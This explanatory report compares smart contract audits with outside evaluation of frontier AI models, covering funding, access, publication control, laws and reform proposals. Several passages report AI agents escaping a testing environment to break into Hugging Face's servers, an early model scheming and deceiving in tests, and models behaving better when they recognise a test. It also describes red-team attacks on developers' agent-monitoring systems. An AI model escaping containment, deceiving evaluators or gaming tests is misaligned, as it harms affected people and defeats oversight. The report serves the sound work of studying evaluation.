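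Regulation 2022/2554 (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, sets digital resilience rules for financial companies, including crypto companies with a MiCA license. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year, using independent testers who may be their own employees. The law lists suitable methods, including source code review "where feasible". The most important firms must also undergo simulated attacks every three years. Outside testers who carry out these attacks need suitable expertise and professional indemnity insurance that covers negligence. This insurance requirement comes closest to making a reviewer pay for its mistakes, but it applies only to the simulated attacks, not to ordinary smart contract audits.

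Dubai's crypto regulator, VARA, licenses companies that provide crypto services. Its Technology and Information Rulebook requires them to hire an independent outside auditor to assess vulnerabilities and simulate attacks at least once a year, and before they introduce new systems or products. An exchange would therefore need an outside audit before launching a new smart contract. The company still chooses and pays the auditor.

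Under guidelines in force since June 2023, Hong Kong's securities regulator holds crypto trading platforms responsible for making sure that an independent assessor has audited a token's smart contract before they list it. The audit should establish, with a high level of confidence, that the contract has no vulnerabilities. A platform that lists hundreds of tokens has more to lose from a lenient auditor than a project that needs one badge, so this rule should reduce the temptation to look for one. But the platform may rely on an audit that someone else commissioned if it can show that this is reasonable, so the token's issuer may still choose the auditor.

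In the United States, the FBI recommended independent audits in 2022, but only as advice to investors. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on dollar-backed tokens, requires accounting firms to examine issuers' reserves every month but doesn't require code audits. It leaves standards for technology risks to regulators and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Landsman and colleagues quote David Sacks, the White House's adviser on crypto, who said in March 2025 that the industry was "well past due" for audit standards of its own.

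A legal requirement can make more companies buy audits, but it doesn't by itself make auditors more careful. It may increase demand for the cheapest acceptable report. The Hong Kong rule is more likely than the others to avoid this because the platform's license depends on how well it vets tokens.

### Certifying what audits leave out

None of these arrangements for code reviewers would have protected Bybit or Kelp, where the weakness was in how people or outside systems approved transactions. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit that helps crypto projects respond to attacks, has written a certification standard for this kind of operational security and published a first version for comment in November 2025. Audit firms can assess clients against it, and Dedaub announced in September 2026 that it would.

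In *Beyond the Audit*, Bonuccelli makes the case for Dedaub's new service. A code audit normally doesn't cover how a project handles its keys, whether a thief could take over its website address, or who makes decisions when an alarm goes off at 3 a.m. Dedaub used AI to classify 135 large thefts from January 2024 to August 2026. Operational security failures caused 44 of them, about a third, but accounted for two-thirds of the losses. Without the largest theft, that share falls to 53 percent.

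The trend is less clear. In Dedaub's data, operational failures caused 34 percent of losses in the first eight months of 2026, while Hacken blamed them for 88 percent in the second quarter. The periods differ, and Dedaub classified one of the largest thefts of 2026 as having a mixed cause, so much of the gap may come from how each firm sorted a few big cases. Both firms sell services that address the problems they describe.

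A shared standard would solve one problem that code audits still have, because every assessor would check the same list. But the project still hires and pays the assessor and gets a certificate to display, so assessors could compete on leniency just as auditors can. Certificates can also go out of date quickly, since a team can change who holds its keys in an afternoon. The program is too new to show whether certified projects lose less money.

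SEAL depends on donations, and the projects that benefit from its work have been slow to pay for it. Harrison (2026) reported in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* that three SEAL projects had asked for a total of $370,000 in a funding round that opened in September. More than two months later, they had raised $206. After a contributor complained publicly in November, donations rose to about $47,000. One of the three would maintain SEAL's security guidelines, and another would collect every DeFi protocol's audits in one place, making auditors much easier to compare. SEAL has other donors, including the Ethereum Foundation, so the shortfall doesn't mean SEAL will close. But anyone could use a public collection of audits without paying for it, and the auditors with the worst records have the least reason to contribute.

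## How is the evaluation of AI models paid for and reported?

The developers of the most capable AI models choose their evaluators, the outside organizations that test the models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Blockchain projects choose their auditors in much the same way, but AI developers don't always pay for the work. METR, one of the best known evaluators, takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and internal records. In return for access, developers usually keep some control over what it publishes.

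### Who the evaluators are

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people overseeing them. SecureBio focuses on biological risks. Government bodies also test models, notably Britain's AI Security Institute. In September 2026 the consulting firm Accenture entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

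Developers often use several evaluators for one model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. OpenAI said it had also worked with the American and British government institutes.

A developer can also turn an evaluator away. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing, but it chose the tester. Two weeks after that report, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

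### Who pays

METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, plus a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote on a forum that it was open to them within limits.

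METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally charge for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR could presumably buy a lot of tokens with its $71 million in commitments, but it can't buy access to a model that isn't for sale. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would lose most of its ability to study that developer, though the financial loss would be small.

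Accenture's arrangement is closer to a smart contract audit. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic funds the work directly, and Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

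A month later, Anthropic announced that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial condition. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Faculty is much smaller, and its managers could easily come to depend on this one client.

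Other evaluators have less obvious ties to AI companies. Epoch AI, which runs standard tests of AI ability, relies mainly on donors. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But OpenAI paid for the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and Epoch AI made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Apollo Research started with charitable grants, but that doesn't show who pays for its current work on OpenAI's models. Goodfire, a venture-funded company that studies the inner workings of models, now assesses OpenAI, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors.

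### What evaluators get to see

The oldest kind of evaluation tests one model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such evaluations since GPT-4 and describes them as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. For o3, it gave the testers early versions of the model as well as the final launch candidates.

Evaluators also review developers' reports on the risks of their own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to act against human intentions in dangerous ways. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer working this way can find gaps in the argument but has to take the company's facts on trust.

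In a third kind of evaluation, outsiders attack a developer's safety systems. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise it ran at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organization. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

METR has started to assess whole companies too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how their staff used and monitored AI. A test before launch would miss much of this, because a developer can run a powerful model internally for months, or never release it.

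### Who controls what gets published?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

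The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a competitor would like often also shows how risky a model is.

Both companies have since announced terms, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in a November post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these terms with those of METR's other work in 2026.

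| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, February to March | Internal models and private information | Each company approved which private information METR could disclose |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October | An internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
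| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, announced in October | Roughly what its own risk staff see | No veto, but redactions in set categories |
| OpenAI's terms for four assessors, announced in November | Whatever falls within each assessor's scope | Redactions of confidential information, and requests for delay |

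A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to be published may soften criticism in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues said they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR staff members laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories the two have defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may publicly describe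 the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. But some evaluators may have less freedom to publish than METR. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic admitted approving reports from new evaluators.

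Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Both give outside reviewers desks and laptops inside the company. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners work for a government with legal powers over the bank, and the bank can't remove them.

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large study from inside Anthropic. METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, nearly seven times the effort of the median Trail of Bits audit. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

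METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the speedup. Readers can check part of the case, because METR published its analysis of Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI ability. Those scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

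METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable motive, and withholding the information perhaps even benefits safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

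These redactions do not seem "narrow". One possible reason is that METR had started the study two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, and under the study's own terms Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Another is that the set categories can cover a lot of material. A study of how a company does its research will consist largely of trade secrets, so even a modest redaction rule could remove most of the evidence.

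Earlier redactions were less of a problem. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions. METR thought that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

METR has also criticized Anthropic openly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR's dependence on access has not stopped it from criticizing the company. This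 is good evidence about METR, which has plenty of donors, but much weaker evidence about an evaluator that depends on fees for its income.

### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissals

Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. A fixed scope is useful to readers if the assessor publishes it, because they can then see which questions it didn't examine. Delays matter more here than for a slower technology, since a warning published after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

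The agreements followed a dispute about contact with evaluators. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

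ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

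OpenAI has not said which information was involved, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so it had not cut METR off. The more likely harm is that employees will speak less openly. The three researchers feared that the communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and an embedded evaluator learns much less from people who are afraid to talk.

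### How developers quote the results

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore chooses which findings to include, although METR and some other evaluators also publish their own accounts.

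OpenAI said o3's outside testers provided "an additional layer of validation for key risks." METR was more guarded about its own contribution. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR explained that it had worked quickly and expected the model to score higher with more effort. A rushed test tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. METR added that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself."

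OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 follows the evaluator's report more closely. OpenAI reported METR's judgment that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to copy itself and escape control. In its own report, METR reached the same conclusion but explained that it relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how the model was trained. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Readers of the system card alone would not have learned how much METR's conclusion depended on OpenAI.

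Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of the model, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in tests. Anthropic said it had since dealt with the problem, but readers had to rely mainly on its word that the final version was better, because Apollo's advice concerned the early one.

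### What the law requires

Neither of the two main laws on the most capable models makes developers hire an outside evaluator.

| Law | Duty to evaluate | Duty to use outsiders | Licenses for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Yes, for models that pose a systemic risk | No | None for this work |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries | No, but they must disclose how far outsiders were involved | None |

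Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic and OpenAI, generally commit to using qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Act provides for officially approved assessors for certain high-risk products, but not for general-purpose models. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not legally binding.

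No law sets a common standard for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, and writing one would be difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. METR has said that it doesn't claim to have audited anything.

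## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluation?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of smart contract audits with AI evaluation, so the parallels here are original and untested. Reformers usually look to older industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes lessons from financial auditing, aviation, product testing and penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their systems. Many of its authors work for AI evaluators, so they have a stake in the reforms they recommend.

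### State what the evaluator tested

Users who saw Merlin's score of 90 or Balancer's four logos couldn't tell what the auditors had left out. The same can happen when a developer says a well-known evaluator has tested its model. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them had consisted of informal pilots.

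Some evaluators now describe the limits of their work carefully. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it stated that it had read the version dated February 11. It later published a second version of the review and explained how the two differed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

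*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this practice a rule. A finding would apply to one version of a system, used for stated purposes under stated conditions, and the evaluator would list what it had excluded and how those exclusions limit the conclusion. For example, a good result for a model that drafts emails would not carry over to the same model screening job applicants.

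Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a related proposal that evaluators build each evaluation around trying to verify or refute the developer's own safety claims. Readers would then know what question the evaluator was answering. But a developer could make only claims that are easy to defend, much as a protocol's team can leave its worst contract out of an audit.

The main objection to all this detail is that few people will read it. Many DeFi users couldn't follow their audit reports. Buyers need something simpler, and simple marks can work. Brundage and colleagues note that the mark of UL, a product-testing company, appears on 22 billion products a year, and hardly anyone buying a toaster asks to see the test report. However, AI evaluators lack the agreed standard that toaster testers have, so a safety mark for models would be closer to CertiK's score than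 to the UL mark.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which show how much an auditor checked for itself and how much it took on trust. These levels are better than a safety score because they grade the audit, not the product. A hurried buyer could still assume that a thoroughly audited model is safe.

### Test before, during and after release

Balancer's developers added their most vulnerable pools ten days after an audit ended, and AI developers change their products far more often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Each major release or incident would trigger a separate review,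 and software would continuously monitor the system's behavior for changes.

The UK AI Security Institute also suggests testing models at intervals, including when outsiders release something that makes existing models more capable. Similarly, old smart contract code becomes riskier when thieves acquire better tools.

This lesson needs extending for AI, because a model can do damage before its release. A smart contract can't lose users' money until it is running and they have deposited some. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from a testing environment, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote more generally that "External deployment is just no longer the important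 barrier for harm," in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Apollo Research stands to benefit from earlier testing because it does that work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face incident still supports Apollo's argument.

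Testing more often isn't always better, because a quick check after every update could miss how the change affects the whole system, as Sherlock's review of Euler probably did. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on specialized safety evaluation of the most capable models. It would make sense to leave routine checks to software and save those people for reviews of whole systems.

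The results of testing after release are often easier to act on in AI than in DeFi. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, whereas some old contracts can't even be paused. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, it can't fully withdraw the model because anyone may have kept a copy.

### Look beyond the usual scope

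Gattermayer and colleagues found that most of the money lost at audited projects was lost in attacks outside the scope of every known audit. AI evaluations may have a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments mostly covered the models themselves. Evaluators typically couldn't see how the company made decisions, what its safety culture was like, or which systems it used internally. According to Apollo Research, a model test also leaves out things like whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff react when a model does something worrying.

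Kalkar and colleagues worry about a different omission, harms that are not catastrophic. Of the eight American laws and bills they list, three focus on catastrophic risks, including the only two listed as mandatory for developers. They report that Anthropic offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only on imminent catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Software that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would probably fall well short of that scale, and no evaluator following such a law would look for it.

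However, the crypto figures don't prove that auditors look in the wrong places. If audits prevented every theft within their scope, all the remaining thefts would be outside it, and moving auditors elsewhere would be a mistake. No comparable count of AI incidents seems to exist, so we don't know what share of them falls outside the scope of evaluations. With a wider scope, the same number of people would also examine everything less thoroughly.

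Limiting the damage from whatever evaluators miss is a safer way to apply the lesson. Trail of Bits says that traditional audits rarely address this kind of weakness, and it recommends designing protocols that can survive the theft of a key. An AI developer can likewise restrict which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, so that a mistaken judgment about the model doesn't lead directly to disaster. These restrictions are worth having however much AI harm turns out to come from parts that nobody examined.

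### Reward finding flaws

Bug bounties pay researchers only for finding flaws, and Landsman and colleagues found weak evidence that protocols with bounties had fewer hacks. Paying AI evaluators this way would conflict with the rules that evaluators are writing for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Kalkar and colleagues rule out paying evaluators more for finding more failures. This is reasonable, because an evaluator paid per failure has a reason to exaggerate minor problems. Smart contract judges can often settle a dispute by running the attack on a copy of the blockchain, but it is much harder to demonstrate whether a model would deceive its developer in some future situation.

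Bounties are most useful for problems that are easy to reproduce, such as security flaws and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. Brundage and colleagues support such bounties alongside formal tests. They also want legal protection for researchers who break a company's terms of use in good faith. Even with that protection, the public can test only what it can access, which excludes unreleased models.

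The security researcher samczsun objects in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks* that a bounty is a passive defense, because a project has to hope that an honest hacker finds the flaw first. The objection is at least as strong for AI, because an unclaimed bounty for finding a dangerous ability could mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody skilled enough has looked for it.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a game-theory model to identify another danger. If governments mainly reward auditors for catching unsafe behavior, companies can learn to behave well enough to pass, which leaves auditors with little to catch and no reason to develop better methods. The paper recommends paying auditors unless they turn out to have missed something they should have found. That is closer to Sherlock's cover scheme than to a bounty, and it has the same practical difficulty, since someone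 must discover the mistake before the payment can be withheld.

### Don't rely on reputation alone

Large smart contract auditors seem to lose business for only a few months after a client is hacked. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives reputation more weight, arguing that public audits encourage companies to reduce risks because failing one can damage a company's name. But this works only if the evaluator is willing to fail a client. The forum question *Would more model evals teams be good?* asks what would happen if governments required a certificate from an approved evaluator. Developers might choose the most lenient one.

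Reputation could matter more in AI than in DeFi because the audience is smaller and better informed. Donors, researchers and competing evaluators read METR's reports closely, and METR could lose both its funding and its staff after a serious failure. Smart contract auditors recover quickly after a hack, but this may not mean that reputation is a weak check on them, since one hack among many clients is poor evidence of carelessness.

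But even an attentive audience needs a record to judge. In the earlier invented example, in which many hacks were outside an auditor's scope, the public needed results from about 230 clients to identify a careless auditor. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's releases at about two months. An evaluator that tested every release from four developers would complete 24 evaluations a year, so it would need almost ten years to reach 230. The public would have to wait even longer if AI failures were rarer or less visible than hacks.

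### How the two markets differ

Anyone can look up when thieves robbed Cetus and how much they took. If a criminal gets help from an AI model, the developer may be the only one who finds out, and experts may disagree about whether the help made any difference. Some harms may also take years to appear. These differences make reputation, lawsuits and refunds weaker penalties for AI evaluators than for smart contract auditors, and they strengthen the case for having someone inspect the evaluators' work directly. People in DeFi have also had hundreds of thefts to learn from, but nobody would want to learn about catastrophic AI risks from repeated catastrophes.

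With so few developers to work for, an AI evaluator risks a larger share of its revenue by being frank than a smart contract auditor does. An auditor with 1,000 equal clients loses 0.1 percent of its business when a harsh report drives one away, while an evaluator with four equal clients loses a quarter. Doing a developer a favor is also less risky for the evaluator, because only three others could leave if it came out. According to Brundage and colleagues, other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator paid equally by its clients would need at least seven of them to stay below 15 percent, and few companies build frontier models. Developers also depend on evaluators, since a developer that publicly lost a respected one would have to explain why.

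A hack mainly hurts the protocol's own depositors, who can take their money elsewhere. A protocol can fail after one theft, so its developers have a strong reason to want a real audit even if they also want a badge. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, however, may never have used the model, and its developer may lose few customers over the attack. Market pressure is therefore likely to produce too little AI evaluation, which is an argument for legal requirements.

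METR refuses payment from AI companies, which removes the simplest reason to please a client, so findings about smart contract firms that live on fees apply to it less directly. But donations create ties too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had come under attack for being close to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes staff moving between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund both research and evaluation.

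Gyges (2026), the most severe critic of METR's role, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. The second point is correct and important. The social ties don't show that METR has reached a wrong conclusion, and METR has criticized Anthropic in public several times. But the ties do make it harder for METR to convince skeptics when its findings are favorable.

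Finally, contract code follows the same rules in an auditor's test as it does in use. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a contract, even if the evaluators are equally careful.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Since evaluators depend on so few developers, the most direct reform is to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. In January, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay evaluators. They listed insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as options, but didn't recommend one.

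Kalkar and colleagues have since worked out a detailed plan for a compulsory fund. Companies would pay fees into it on a sliding scale. For each evaluation, qualified evaluators would submit plans stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they needed. An independent committee would choose among the plans, and the fund would pay the selected evaluator as the evaluator completed agreed stages of the work. The developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or too little expertise, but couldn't pick a replacement.

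Their main argument is based on credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. They also point out that drug companies have paid for American drug reviews since 1992, and that public companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors. The drug and auditing precedents show that a government can make an industry pay for its own scrutiny. They give less support for assigning evaluators, because a government agency reviews the drugs itself and public companies still choose their own auditors.

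Better evidence on assignment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Pollution is also far easier to measure again than a model's tendency to deceive.

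If the managers of a central fund are slow, ill-informed or under political pressure, every evaluation suffers. A bidding process could also take longer than the two months between releases, unless the fund assigned evaluators for a year or more at a time. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions their plan needs don't exist yet. Their own organizations work on AI evaluation and could benefit from guaranteed funding for it.

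Governments could instead do the testing themselves. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also warn that public agencies struggle to match private salaries. Neither public money nor a pooled fund is enough if the developer can refuse access, as when Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British institute.

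### Licensed verifiers

American lawmakers have shown more interest in licensing evaluators than in assigning them. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the main measures.

| Measure | Status | Must developers be evaluated? | Who approves evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, a voluntary pilot | The state, up to five |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | Not specified |
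| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, very large developers every six months | US Department of Commerce |

Licensing would make it harder for the AI equivalent of a $300 audit firm to enter the market. More importantly, a licensing body can inspect evaluators' work without waiting for a disaster, as the American audit regulator does with accountants. This suits AI evaluation, where failures are often hidden.

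The objection to licensing evaluators is that nobody yet knows what a good evaluator should have to prove, so a license could give weak methods official approval. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would first check expertise and conflicts of interest, license each evaluator only for particular kinds of work, and add requirements as methods improve.

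California will license evaluators but not require anyone to hire them, so its license could become another badge. Illinois will require audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of the developers, but if developers still choose among qualified auditors, they can look for a lenient one. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which makes a favorable report more valuable to careless companies as well as careful ones.

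Another federal proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026, would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This could protect honest evaluators from lawsuits by angry developers. It would also remove one of the few penalties for carelessness, so the licensing body would have to inspect evaluators' work thoroughly.

### Standards backed by insurers

An insurer that paid for the evaluation and also covered the developer's losses would lose money whenever the evaluation was too generous. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural customers for honest audits, although the paper's contributors include staff from several companies, among them an AI insurance business.

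Sherlock badly underpriced its cover, which is a reason for caution about AI insurance. AI insurers have even less history to base their prices on, and the losses from a single catastrophe could exceed everything they own. They may refuse to cover the worst risks. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers had already asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies.

Insurance also covers only the costs a developer would have to pay. If the victims of a cyberattack can't win a case against the developer, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to demand better safeguards against such attacks. Insurer-backed standards should therefore work best for frequent, moderate harms with clear rules on who is liable, such as a business customer's losses from a faulty product.

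### A guaranteed right to publish

The more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports, and say an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture appears to fail that condition at Anthropic, since it is a very large user of Anthropic's programming tool.

Developers usually reply that reports can reveal trade secrets or help criminals. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing too much about a test can spoil it for later use. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the developer and the oversight body, while the public gets a standard statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.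 Apollo already has a modest version of this protection, because OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such an explanation is a small burden for a developer and would have been very useful to the depositors who relied on Balancer's badges.

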